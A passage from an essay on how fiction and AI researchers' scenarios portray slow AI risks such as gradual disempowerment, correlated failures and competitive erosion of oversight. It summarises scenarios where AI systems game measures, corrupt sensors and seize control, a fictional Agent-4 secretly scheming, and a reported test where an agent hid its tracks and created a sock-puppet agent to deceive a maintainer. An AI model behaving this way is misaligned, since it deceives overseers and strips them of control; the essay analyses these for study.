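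Forster shows the decay through complaints. Vashti's music develops gasping sighs. She complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which forwards complaints to a Central Committee that doesn't accept them directly. After a while she hears the sighs as part of the tune. Other people get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater. Then one day the beds fail to appear all over the world. People decide that somebody is meddling with the Machine to make himself king, and they want to kill him. The Committee of the Mending Apparatus calms them by confessing that the Apparatus itself needs mending. Some time later the whole communication system stops without warning, and Vashti and Kuno die with their city, Kuno comforted that people still live on the surface.

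Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops" contains both gradual disempowerment and a correlated failure, which its crowd mistakes for an attack. Forster explicitly rules out a culprit. The Central Committee announced the changes, such as abolishing the respirators that people needed to visit the surface, but it no more caused them than kings caused war. People knew their own duties, but nobody understood the Machine as a whole. The scenes show the results, but the narrator needs a paragraph of commentary to explain where they came from, much as Abbott would have predicted.

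Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008) also begins after the decline has happened. People left a rubbish-covered Earth for a five-year cruise, and 700 years later their descendants are still aboard, too fat to walk, each watching a screen from a floating chair. When one passenger's screen goes off, she notices the ship's pool for the first time. The film follows a small robot that compacts rubbish.

The film uses a row of portraits of the ship's captains to show, in a few seconds and without dialogue, how they gradually delegated command to the autopilot. The portraits hang in order, and in each one the captain is fatter than the one before and the autopilot behind him is a little closer to the viewer.

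After showing how humans have come to depend on machines over seven centuries aboard a spaceship, *WALL-E* introduces a villain. The ship's autopilot, a wheel with a red eye like HAL's, refuses to return to Earth because a chief executive, dead for centuries, ordered it not to and nobody cancelled the order. The captain struggles to his feet and switches it off. The ship lands, and the passengers take up farming. The ending is charming, but it has the captain undo seven centuries of habit by switching off one machine.

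### Helpers who do what people asked

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots harm people by serving them well. Underhill sells household robots, and a rival firm arrives with humanoids whose rule is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". The humanoids cook, clean and build better than anyone else. Underhill's wife is delighted with them, and people sign over their property to get them.

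Williamson shows the harm through Underhill's daily life. The humanoids take away the kitchen knives because people cut themselves, stop him from driving, and rebuild his home with doors that open only for them. When people are unhappy about this, the humanoids treat the unhappiness with drugs or brain surgery. Underhill's lodger turns out to be their inventor, who designed them to end war and has since been trying to stop them. He fails, and they operate on him too. He wakes up cheerful and remembers nothing. On the way home, Underhill assures the humanoid driving him that he is very happy, and folds his hands because there is nothing left to do.

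No one in the story means any harm, but one inventor wrote one rule and one coordinated system carries it out, so the harm resembles the failure of a badly designed machine more than the sum of many ordinary decisions. The beginning is the most structural part, when each household signs up because the service is better and Underhill's business collapses as a result.

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is a detective story in which the suspects turn out to be innocent. Giant computers called the Machines run the world economy well, and there is no war or hunger. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, notices small errors, such as overproduced steel, a late canal in Mexico, and a mercury mine that is short of its quota. He suspects that a society opposed to the Machines is sabotaging them, and he interviews the officials in charge of the world's four regions.

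Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds, explains that the Machines made the errors themselves. The errors cost members of the society their influential jobs but hurt them as little as possible. The Machines did this because they must not allow humanity to come to harm, and losing the Machines would harm it. Byerley protests that people have lost any say in their future. Calvin answers that they never really had one, because they were always at the mercy of economic and social forces they did not understand. The story ends with Byerley calling this horrible and Calvin suggesting that it may be wonderful.

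The clues are figures in production reports, where the trouble in the benefits office would also have shown up. Asimov made a plot from them by including a character in authority who cared about small discrepancies and had time to travel.

### One worker's life

Kurt Vonnegut worked in public relations for General Electric before writing *Player Piano* (1952). In the novel, machines do nearly all the work in America, and a computer decides how many refrigerators the country needs. Engineers and managers with doctorates run things. Nearly everyone else lives in a comfortable house but can choose only between the army and a road-mending corps. The protagonist, Paul Proteus, is a successful factory manager who is losing faith in this system.

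Years earlier, Proteus had helped record the hand movements of Rudy Hertz, the best machinist in the plant, on a tape that then ran the lathes without him. When they meet again in a bar, Hertz is proud that they picked him, not angry, and puts a coin in the player piano in Proteus's honour. In another scene, a woman whose washing machine has broken is secretly glad, because doing the laundry by hand gives her something to do. Vonnegut lets these people be comfortable and uses what pleases them to show what they have lost.

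Proteus becomes the figurehead of a rebellion, and the rebels smash his city's machines. Within hours, people gather round a wrecked drinks machine and happily help a man repair it. The leaders give themselves up. Vonnegut includes the rebel hero a publisher might have asked for, but has him defeated by people's ordinary pleasure in fixing things.

Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003), a short novel published free online, begins in a burger restaurant where a man named Jacob works. The restaurant installs software called Manna, which tells each worker through a headset what to do next, down to which bin to empty. The toilets become cleaner than ever, and other chains buy the software. The systems exchange information about staff, so a worker rejected by one cannot get a job at any of the chains. Kim and colleagues simulated this danger with language models 22 years later. Robots eventually replace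 the workers, and the unemployed live in free, dull housing that they cannot leave.

The early chapters give perhaps the clearest account in fiction of how a sensible purchase becomes a trap, because Jacob is present for every step. The benefits-office caseworker saw every step too, but the software made her job easier, whereas Manna makes Jacob's worse from the first day. The ending is weaker because it relies on luck. Brain wanted to show that the same technology could serve everyone, but Jacob reaches the Australian utopia where it does only because his father had bought shares in it years earlier.

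### An institution as the main character

*The Wire* (2002–2008) and *Chernobyl* (2019) solve problems that a story about AI drift would face, though neither is about AI. *The Wire* shows harm through the gap between official figures and what the audience has just watched. The mayor needs crime to fall, so police commanders record serious assaults as minor ones. A former detective who now teaches recognises the same trick when he hears how his school prepares for its tests.

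The Wire ends with younger characters taking over the roles of older ones. A boy the audience has known since he was at school becomes a robber like one who has died, another becomes the new street addict, and a careful young detective starts going behind his bosses' backs as his predecessor did. By then viewers know these roles so well that a few seconds of each successor are enough to show who has taken over which one.

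*Chernobyl*, a five-part drama about the 1986 nuclear accident, explains the explosion only in the final episode. Until then, the audience wonders how a reactor could explode when the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button. At the trial, the scientist Valery Legasov puts up red cards for everything that raises the reactor's power and blue cards for everything that lowers it. The blue cards disappear, and then the shutdown rods, which have graphite tips, briefly raise the power when they go in. Legasov says the Soviet Union built them that way because it was cheaper.

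Every Soviet reactor of this type had the flaw, so this is also a drama about many systems sharing one fault, although only one exploded. The writer, Craig Mazin, explained an interacting system to a mass audience with pieces of coloured card. He had to bend the facts to do it, since the real Legasov was not at the trial. He also gave viewers someone to hate, Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who bullies his staff into continuing the test.

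### Three works from 2025

Ray Nayler's novel *Where the Axe Is Buried* (2025) starts from something very like gradual disempowerment. Western countries have handed government over to AI prime ministers, a change called the Rationalization. In his review, the novelist Cory Doctorow (2025) says the AIs propose policies to compliant legislatures, and the results look good, with peace, modest prosperity and real progress on poverty and carbon emissions. The control is soft but hard to escape, and it limits people's careers and daily lives. A visitor from a police state is relieved that London's cameras are used to sell her things instead of to find a reason to punish her.

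Nayler's novel mostly leaves out how people came to accept this. Speculiction's *Review of Where the Axe Is Buried by Ray Nayler* (2025) complains that he gives it only a handful of paragraphs, and the reviewer never quite believed in it. Nayler and Forster both start after the decline, but Forster's readers can watch the Machine get worse.

More of the plot comes from the other half of Nayler's world, an authoritarian Federation whose president moves his mind into a new body whenever the old one fails. In an interview for Cosmic Log's *dictators exploit new technologies in fact and fiction* (2025), Nayler explained that the president stages coups against his own government so that he can promise to correct its mistakes, and that the population is more or less in on it. The idea is subtle, but the president is still an immortal tyrant. Rival underground groups are also chasing an invention,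 and both halves of the world break down with help from "shadowy but powerful cabals", in the words of a review on Hardcover's page for *Where the Axe Is Buried*.

M. L. Clark, reviewing the novel for Strange Horizons, finds something closer to a story of gradual decline without a villain in the minor characters. One man thought little about the system he lived in until he lost someone, and the president's doctor is a coward and knows it. Clark argues that people cannot escape the system because they are the system. That reading fits the characters, but the novel still gives readers an obvious man to blame.

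Laila Lalami's *The Dream Hotel* (2025) relies little on a villain. When Sara Hussein, a museum archivist and mother of twins, lands in Los Angeles after a conference, officers tell her that an algorithm rates her as likely to harm her husband, partly because of dreams recorded by her sleep implant. They hold her for 21 days of observation, but each small breach of the rules, such as the wrong hairstyle, lengthens the stay, and months later she is still there. Congress created the system after a massacre on live television. The private company that runs the centre earns money from the women's work, so nobody in charge has a reason to hurry their release.

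Lalami makes the harm visible by showing both the real Sara, who is tired and short-tempered, and the file about her, in which every irritable remark counts as evidence against her. One guard is spiteful, but a kind one would have to enforce the same rules. Sara gets out after persuading other women to stop working, which makes holding her more trouble than it is worth, but the algorithm goes on scoring everybody else.

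Park Chan-wook's film *No Other Choice* (2025) is a black comedy about a man who wants a villain and cannot find one. Man-su has spent 25 years in the paper industry when new American owners lay him off. The people who dismiss him say they have no other choice. Few jobs remain, so Man-su decides to murder the men who are better qualified for the next one. His victims share his skills, his pride in paper and his trouble at home.

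Man-su gets the job. The factory now runs on AI, and he walks through it alone, cheerfully supervising machines that hardly need him. Park has made the hero a murderer, so the audience has plenty to blame him for, but his crimes don't explain the empty factory, which would have been just as empty without them. The AI is on screen only for the last few minutes, and a viewer could easily remember the film as one about a killer.

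### When an outage becomes an attack

Correlated failure looked like the easiest of the three risks to film, yet screenwriters and novelists often add an attacker. Robert Harris's thriller *The Fear Index* (2011) is set around the Flash Crash. Alexander Hoffmann, a physicist who runs a hedge fund in Geneva, has built a trading program called VIXAL-4 that profits from other people's fear. VIXAL-4 turns out to be behind a break-in at his house, the spending of his money and what seems to be an effort to drive him mad, all of which it uses to study fear. The program has already placed its bets when the market collapses, and it survives Hoffmann's attempt to burn it.

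Harris turned the many trading programs of the real crash into a single cunning mind with a victim. In 2015 American prosecutors gave the real crash a culprit too. They charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to it by spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. Many economists doubted that one man could have caused such a crash, but a story about him was much better than one about trading programs interacting.

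In Netflix's *Zero Day* (2025), computer systems fail across the United States for one minute. Planes and trains crash, and thousands of people die. A retired president leads the investigation and finds that the culprits are politicians and a technology billionaire who wanted to frighten the country back into unity. The series came out seven months after a routine CrowdStrike update stopped millions of computers without any conspiracy.

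In Rumaan Alam's novel *Leave the World Behind* (2020), two families in a holiday house lose television, telephones and the internet, and never learn why. In the 2023 film, however, one character describes a three-stage plan for making a country destroy itself, and the events fit it.

After an attack, the survivors can hunt for the attacker, and the hunt can end. An ordinary outage leads to a technical inquiry, which can be good drama even though it sounds dull, as in the most gripping hour of *Chernobyl*.

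### Oversight that nobody can afford

The competitive erosion of oversight is the hardest of the three to find in fiction about AI. *Writing Doom* ends just as the writers in it reach the subject. *The Wire* comes close with Cedric Daniels, who becomes Baltimore's police commissioner and refuses to falsify the crime figures. The politicians need the false figures, so Daniels resigns and a less scrupulous man replaces him. Daniels is in the same position as the manager who wants to keep the safety reviewers, except that the pressure on him comes from an election instead of a market.

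In *Fail Safe* (1964), from a novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, rivalry with the Soviet Union weakens human checks on machines. An electronic fault sends American bombers to attack Moscow. The pilots have orders to ignore any voice on the radio once they pass a certain point, since the enemy could imitate one. When the president begs them to turn back, they keep flying. The rule made sense as a defence against Soviet tricks, but it removed the last chance for a person to correct a mistake. The president has New York bombed to convince the Soviet leaders that the attack was an accident.

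Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*, which Columbia Pictures released the same year, is also about American bombers that cannot be called back, but in it an insane general sends them. It came out first and was far more successful. It is also a very funny comedy, so its success is weak evidence that audiences prefer an insane general to an electrical fault.

### Smuggled villains and failed rebels

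Many of these works still have a character to hate, so one could object that they are really villain stories. The table covers what would happen without that character.

| Work | Main risk | Nearest thing to a villain | Would the harm still happen without them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Machine Stops* | Disempowerment, correlated failure | The Central Committee | Yes |
| *WALL-E* | Disempowerment | The autopilot | Partly: the ship could go home, but nobody aboard could walk |
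| "With Folded Hands" | Disempowerment | The humanoids | No |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Disempowerment | The Machines | No |
| *Player Piano* | Disempowerment | Ambitious managers | Yes |
| *Manna* | Disempowerment | The owners of the robots | Yes |
| *The Wire* | Erosion of oversight | Drug lords and police chiefs | Yes, through their successors |
| *Chernobyl* | Correlated failure | Dyatlov | Probably, at some reactor |
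| *Where the Axe Is Buried* | Disempowerment | The president and the cabals | Partly: the AIs would still govern |
| *The Dream Hotel* | Disempowerment | A spiteful guard | Yes |
| *No Other Choice* | Disempowerment | The hero | Yes |
| *Fail Safe* | Erosion of oversight | Nobody who matters | Yes |
| *The Fear Index* | Correlated failure | VIXAL-4 | No |
| *Zero Day* | Correlated failure | The conspirators | No |

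Eight of the fourteen works show gradual decline without a villain. This doesn't show how common such stories are in fiction generally, because most of the works were included as likely exceptions. Three of the eight are not about AI. Of the other five, four are prose and one is a film, *No Other Choice*, where the AI arrives at the end. So the complaint that storytellers avoid AI risks without a culprit seems more accurate for film and television than for novels.

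The owners in *Manna* could share their wealth and choose not to, so a reader may reasonably call them villains. Brain would reply that any owner who bought the software would have acted in much the same way, but nothing in the market forced the owners to put people in housing they cannot leave.

The rebel hero is a separate problem. A rebel is useful because contented characters can't easily show the reader what is wrong. Vashti can't because she likes her life, and the benefits office story had the same difficulty until the writer gave a caseworker a premonition. Kuno, Williamson's inventor, Proteus and Daniels all resist and lose. A rebel's defeat doesn't hide the drift when it happens because other people prefer things as they are, but the captain's victory in *WALL-E* does hide it.

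People also suffer in most of these stories. Forster's city is destroyed, Brain's characters are imprisoned, and Williamson's humanoids operate on people's brains. A benefits office that makes fewer mistakes than before, but where nobody can change a decision, is harder to write about. Asimov came closest. His story fails the test in the table because the Machines know what they are doing, but everybody in it is safe and fed, and they lose only the say Byerley thought they had. He tells it as a conversation between two people in an office.

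The 2004 Hollywood film *I, Robot*, which takes its title from the book that contains Asimov's story, kept a central computer that limits human freedom for humanity's own good. But the film's computer also sends an army of robots into the streets of Chicago, and Will Smith's character destroys the computer.

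## Scenarios and exercises written by AI researchers

AI researchers who worry about slow risks have written their own stories, mostly on internet forums and for one another. They tend to call these stories scenarios, meaning accounts of possible futures intended more to inform judgement than to entertain. Scenarios don't need to attract a paying audience, so their writers can leave out the villain, and several early scenarios have none.

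### A whimper and a bang

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he wrote that the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system catches its makers by surprise, was probably wrong. He described two alternatives, which he called "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

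The whimper comes from the gap between what people want and what they can measure. Machine learning improves by trial and error, so it works best on goals that people can check quickly. It is easier to check whether an advert won a vote than whether it helped the voter choose well, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime.

Suppose the city judges its benefits software by how many refusals applicants overturn on appeal. If the office wrongly refuses 2,592 people a year and one in ten of them appeals and wins, about 260 refusals are overturned. That number would fall to about 130 if the software made half as many mistakes, but also if it made just as many and wrote such discouraging letters that half as many people appealed.

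People would catch tricks like this at first and choose better measures. But as the systems grow more complicated, choosing measures becomes a job for AI as well, and that AI needs a measure of its own. Eventually companies profit by manipulating customers, police forces keep complaints down by suppressing them, and advisers convince investors that their money is changing the world. Christiano doubted there would be a moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while. He was describing gradual disempowerment six years before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper on it.

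The bang starts with training, which tries out an enormous number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would score well too, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to get influence. It might be useful and well behaved for years. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster knocks out several automated systems at once, and others fail in response. If society can no longer recover from a correlated failure on that scale, the influence-seeking systems have no further reason to behave well, and the failure turns into a takeover. The whimper makes this takeover easier by making people dependent on the machines.

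### A world without bad news

The closest the 2019 essay comes to having characters is one example with a voter called Bob and a candidate called Alice. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes one version of the future in more detail. Outer alignment is the problem of giving an AI a goal that matches what people want.

In this story, AI systems design factories, run them and decide which ones to finance. Humans soon stop understanding the designs, so they judge by results, such as whether shareholders get their money and whether American cities survive in war games. The systems cheat on these measures. An AI financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme. A factory and its auditors agree to report revenue that doesn't exist. Drones in a war game let the enemy take a city, because they can corrupt the messages coming out of it so that everything looks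 fine.

Each cheat has a fix. Trainers penalise the adviser when the fraud comes to light, regulators audit the auditors, and the army checks on the city by satellite. These fixes work, but each one also trains the systems a little more to make sure nothing ever looks wrong. After enough rounds, machines have built the cameras, the communication links and most of the investigators. When somebody raises an alarm, one kind of AI auditor reports that all is well, and a more suspicious kind always reports a problem it can't explain to humans. People learn to ignore both. In the end the machines seize the sensors, feed them perfect readings forever, and stop or kill anyone who interferes.

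The story still has no real characters, but its repeated cheating and repairing makes a reader want to know what will go wrong next, because each step solves a problem that an earlier one caused. The benefits office story lacks this suspense because its twelve steps were much alike.

Christiano did not expect events to go quite like this. In the story, he made the technical problem harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected. He also thought a messier story was likely, in which AI systems commit fraud everywhere and civilisation breaks down much earlier. He guessed that the whole transition would take between 3 and 30 years, and wrote that a much faster one would be much scarier.

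### The same ending with different people

A few days earlier, the AI researcher Andrew Critch had published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which reminded Christiano to post his own scenario. Critch's scenario concerns worlds with many powerful actors and nobody in charge. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and someone may wander off and have to catch up, but the group still arrives.

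The main story is "The Production Web". Software that recommends business decisions proves able to do most of a manager's job, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they need nothing from anyone else. They replace their remaining workers on generous terms and sell people plentiful goods at very low prices. This makes it hard to bring a legal case against them, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers. By the time everyone understands the danger, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to stop. Humans die out when the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

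Critch then retells the story with different people doing different things. In the second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, some banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and the strict ones have to relax theirs or fall behind. Every version has the same ending, and a fast one gets most of the way there within a year. This is Tufekci's point about replacement, applied to professions and governments instead of characters. Readers who see several groups fail in the same way are less likely to look for one to blame.

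The form is clever but not gripping, since Critch prints the later versions with the additions and deletions marked. One commenter also objected that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would automate just as fully and trade just as efficiently, and asked why it would end up using its resources against their interests. Competition explains why every firm gives up its human managers, but it explains less well why none of the profit gets back to people.

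### Plush toys for nobody

The blogger L Rudolf L noticed that the online AI risk community wrote a lot of fiction, but that hardly any of it described a realistic AI catastrophe. The few exceptions were about fast takeovers. Many in the community expected something slower, but the blogger described slow catastrophes as "less cinematic".

L Rudolf L's own attempt was "A Disneyland Without Children" (2023). The title is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase for a society with economic and technological marvels but nobody left to benefit from them.

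Two astronauts, Alice and Charlie, arrive at a distant planet. A third, Bob, died in cryonic suspension on the way. Back home, astronomers have seen stars dimming across a region that grows at a third of the speed of light. They call it the Blight, and Alice and Charlie are looking for anything that could help against it. The planet has no lights and no radio. Grey factories cover most of the land, and driverless vehicles run between them.

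The astronauts send down rovers. A convoy flattens the first one that tries to enter a factory, apparently by accident. Another gets in and films an assembly line of purple plush toys dropping into a vehicle. Over the next five days, Alice and Charlie list what else the planet makes, including phones, jewellery and electric cars that nobody drives. Clothes move from warehouse to warehouse until machines recycle them. The computers send one another emails in ordinary language.

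A rover finds a skeleton in a cave on a strip of beach that the factories have not reached. Beside it is a cabinet holding a picture dictionary and a film, which shows stone tools, a pyramid, a mushroom cloud and a figure with wild white hair and a stick of chalk. By this point the reader can tell that the planet is Earth and the astronauts are the aliens.

About thirty newspaper headlines follow. A chief executive resigns because the job has become pointless. Automated companies earn two and a half times the returns of the others, and economic growth reaches 21% a year. A government orders a raid on a company that may be breaking the AI rules, but the government's largely automated police force doesn't carry it out. Companies defeat new regulations in court. During a revolution, crowds swarm the railway lines and trains run them over, and it emerges that an AI chief executive had ordered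 the lines reinforced three weeks earlier. Finally, a starving survivor who is rich on paper but has no say in anything speaks to the camera. Alice and Charlie decide nothing here can help them and leave, while the toys keep coming down the line.

L Rudolf L makes up for the lack of plot in a gradual decline by setting it inside an adventure about astronauts. The astronauts have a goal, the Blight threatens them, and the turning point comes in a cave, but none of this is part of the decline, which is told in a page or two of headlines. Forster's story and *WALL-E* also begin after the damage, but L Rudolf L goes back to list the steps that led to it. The author was fairly happy with the story, though thought it a bit long, and hoped that more fiction like it would give people something besides *The Terminator* to compare AI with.

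### Who buys the toys?

Some readers questioned the economics. One asked who was buying all these products, since a company cannot profit from toys that nobody wants. The reader also asked what had happened to the service industry, and why shareholders hadn't pulled their money out when they saw what was happening. L Rudolf L called these good questions and agreed that this exact future was unlikely, but thought failures of this type were quite plausible.

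The question about customers has a partial answer. Suppose a mine sells ore to a steelworks, the steelworks sells steel to a truck factory, and the truck factory sells trucks to the mine. If each sale is worth 100, all three companies' books balance without any person buying anything. In the 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann described an economy that grows by putting all its output back into production, while its workers get only what they need to keep working. If robots do the work, the economy doesn't need even that much human consumption.

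The mines, vehicles and solar panels in the story make economic sense, but the toy factory doesn't, because a mine has no use for toys. The factory is the story's best image, but it could survive only if some other system had the money and an instruction to keep buying toys, such as a retailer's software that still restocked shops with no customers. L Rudolf L could have added a headline about such a system.

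In a takeover story, having a villain makes readers more forgiving of gaps like this. Skynet's supply chain, for example, can go unexplained. Readers who can't see how the machine got past a safeguard assume that it outsmarted the people who built the safeguard. Without a villain, only the chain of causes can make the story believable, so a missing link does much more damage.

Another reader had been showing the story to people on the political left, many of whom thought AI didn't really work. Some replied that nobody could automate the authorities. This reader thought they needed to see machines that worked badly and spread anyway, but L Rudolf L spends far longer on the exploration than on that part of the history. Headlines are quick to read, but readers have to take each step on trust.

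### Agent-4 and the vote

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, has nearly everything the earlier scenarios lack. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, steals one of its models and stays a few months behind. One of OpenBrain's later systems, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human and secretly plans to build a successor loyal to itself. The company's researchers find signs of this, a memo leaks to the press, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

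The reader then picks an ending. If the committee races on, the AI systems make themselves indispensable, people enjoy a few prosperous years, and then the systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. If it slows down, researchers build an AI that obeys, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power. The leaders mostly have titles instead of names, but they are still individual people, such as the American president and the head of the Chinese Communist Party, rather than impersonal processes.

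*AI 2027* reached far more people than the earlier scenarios, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said in an interview that he had read it. The scheming machine and the vote may explain its reach. Alexander had also written "Meditations on Moloch", which blames a set of incentives. Those incentives are in *AI 2027* too, since the committee races mainly because DeepCent is so close behind, but there the harm comes through a villain.

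There are other explanations for the reach of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before in a well-publicised dispute over the company's exit agreements, and Alexander already had a large readership. The scenario gives dates in the near future, came with detailed forecasts, and has a very well-made website. The closest comparison is Kokotajlo's own "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021), a year-by-year forecast that does not centre on a scheming machine. It drew little attention outside the field until several of its predictions came true. However, Kokotajlo was little known in 2021, and ChatGPT did not exist yet. Nobody seems to have tested a version of *AI 2027* that differs only in having a loyal Agent-4.

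Critics of *AI 2027* often attacked its forecasts of how quickly AI would improve. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a sceptical paper that treats superintelligence as speculation, also criticises the scenario for paying minimal attention to economics. That is a little harsh, since the scenario covers jobs and the stock market, but it answers the question about customers in little more detail than "A Disneyland Without Children" does. The question hardly comes up once Agent-4 and its successors are in charge.

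### Christiano's three years

By November 2026 Christiano himself was warning of something closer to *AI 2027*. He gave a series of lectures in Toronto, and *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him as saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and saw meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview in which he gave a one-in-three chance, without a slowdown, of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

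This is a smaller reversal than it seems. Christiano wrote in *What failure looks like* that if AI advanced fast enough, his expectations would start to resemble the caricature. The biggest change is in the speed he expects. His definition of takeover also depends more on the result than on how it happens. He told the Toronto audience that AI systems would be in control, and that a president who wanted to stop them would have no more chance than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A society at the end of the whimper would fit that description too. But three years leave little time for a whimper, so if Christiano is right, takeover is a more urgent subject for a film-maker than drift.

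He also had a better anecdote than any yet available for slow AI risks. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid its tracks and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the code was fine. The episode is short and involves a liar, a victim and a trick. Field put the fake user in the headline.

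### Where are the rioters?

In most gradual scenarios, people offer little resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this a main objection to Kulveit and colleagues and to Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating risks. In Jedlička's view, both extrapolate present trends and describe plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds the process back.

There are historical reasons to doubt that. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike, partly over AI. Jedlička thinks two camps could form, one of people whose living depends on AI and the other of people who have lost work or independence to it. The European Union, China and the United States would also move at different speeds because their institutions differ. Jedlička therefore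 thinks the arms race in *AI 2027* may be closer to reality than a uniform worldwide decline.

The "social singularity" of the title is a break in society that people cause by expecting superintelligence, whether or not it ever arrives. Expecting an event can help cause it, as when a bank fails because its customers believe that it will. A forecast about AI can also prevent what it predicts by provoking enough resistance.

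The objection is a good one, but it doesn't show that the resistance would win. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen whoever puts it down, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. Some of the forum scenarios also include resistance. Christiano expected popular movements for reform but thought they would be badly aimed. In Critch's scenario, people appeal to governments to shut the companies down, but governments can't do it without a civil war. L Rudolf L includes protests, lawsuits and a revolution.

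Jedlička's objection is encouraging for storytellers. Stories about gradual drift often feel flat because nobody in them resists. If real people would resist, then adding a strike, a split family or a town that bans the software makes the story more accurate as well as more exciting. The story still doesn't need a villain, since a warehouse worker who has lost a job and a nurse whose hospital depends on the same software could both have a point.

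### Asking for the steps

Other critics want more detail about how this would happen. One forum commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* could not see how people who own the AI companies would stop benefiting from them. The commenter also asked why, if everyone were starving while the economy built gold statues to AI gods, a politician wouldn't win an election by promising to stop. The commenter thought a few people were more likely to end up with power than everyone was to lose it, and asked for a simple story, even a caricature, that reached the outcome the paper describes through plausible steps.

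One of the paper's co-authors answered that owners already understand very little about their companies. The co-author had hardly any idea what the companies in their own share portfolio were doing, and suspected that many chief executives didn't know most of what went on in the companies they ran. Much of the damage would also come from competition, with no single shocking act to object to. A chief executive who discovers a harmful practice can close the department responsible, but if every competitor follows the same practice, it will continue without that company.

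That explains how owners could fail to prevent harm but not how they would end up poor, and the commenter was not persuaded. Whether owners would end up poor also affects the choice of villain. If AI leaves a few shareholders in control of everything, the films about wicked moguls are closer to the truth than a story in which nobody wins.

Defenders of gradual scenarios also argue, more generally, that a detailed story is the wrong thing to ask for. "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely," Christiano wrote in 2019. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of happening. Critch's repeated versions support the same argument, because they reach the same ending through different steps.

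Readers tend to find detailed scenarios more convincing, even though each added detail makes a scenario less probable. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break down. The second cannot be more likely, because it also requires the invasion, but the forecasters rated it more than three times as likely. The invasion gave them a cause they could picture. So a vague account of drift may be more probable than *AI 2027* and still convince fewer people. But vagueness also makes weak arguments harder to challenge, since readers can't ask who would buy a product that the scenario never mentions.

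### Playing the part yourself

Some formats depend less on storytelling because the people involved bring about the disaster themselves. The Future of Life Institute's short film *Artificial Escalation* (2023) is a partial example. Military commanders have built AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons, and a crisis over Taiwan unfolds faster than they can follow. Critch had sketched the same danger as a "flash war" and told it twice, once with machines that retaliate automatically and once with humans who act on a faulty warning. The film's characters are frightened professionals, none of them villains, whose own equipment has left them no time to think. But viewers still watch from outside and can easily feel sure they would have shut the systems down.

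In the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies. Over several rounds, they decide what to research, how much to spend on safety and what to agree with their rivals, while facilitators work out the consequences. Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported in 2024 on 43 games played over four years. Races to develop AI repeatedly destabilised the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them in force, and good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

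In the 43 games, volunteers act out the competitive erosion of oversight. Different people fill the same roles from game to game, and if they keep racing, it is hard to blame any one of them. The evidence is limited because it rests on the facilitators' observations and because the designers wrote the rules. They built in a reward for speed because they think the real world has one. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 similar exercises, but in those somebody played the AI, so the villain was one of the players.

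An exercise like this reaches only a roomful of people at a time, whereas *AI 2027* reached a vice-president, but it could be cheap to run. Twelve players could each decide whether to sign off one step in the benefits office, seeing only the saving, the library budget and the last few weeks of complaints. Some would be suspicious by the third step, because people playing a game about AI risk tend to be warier than busy directors. After the last signature, the facilitator would show that yearly wrongful refusals had risen from 1,440 to 2,592 and ask the players who was responsible.

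## How far films and novels change what people fear

A shortage of drift stories can skew what people worry about only if stories affect worry. A story can make a danger come to mind, change how likely it seems, or move people to act, and campaigners often treat these three effects as one.

People can think a danger is likely without worrying about it or acting on it. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies. In a Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at about one in three on average, and about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Yet most seldom worried about it. About 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, but hardly anyone wrote a letter, signed a petition or joined a group. Fiske compared the average citizen to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three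 chance of dying and went on with normal life.

### *The Day After*

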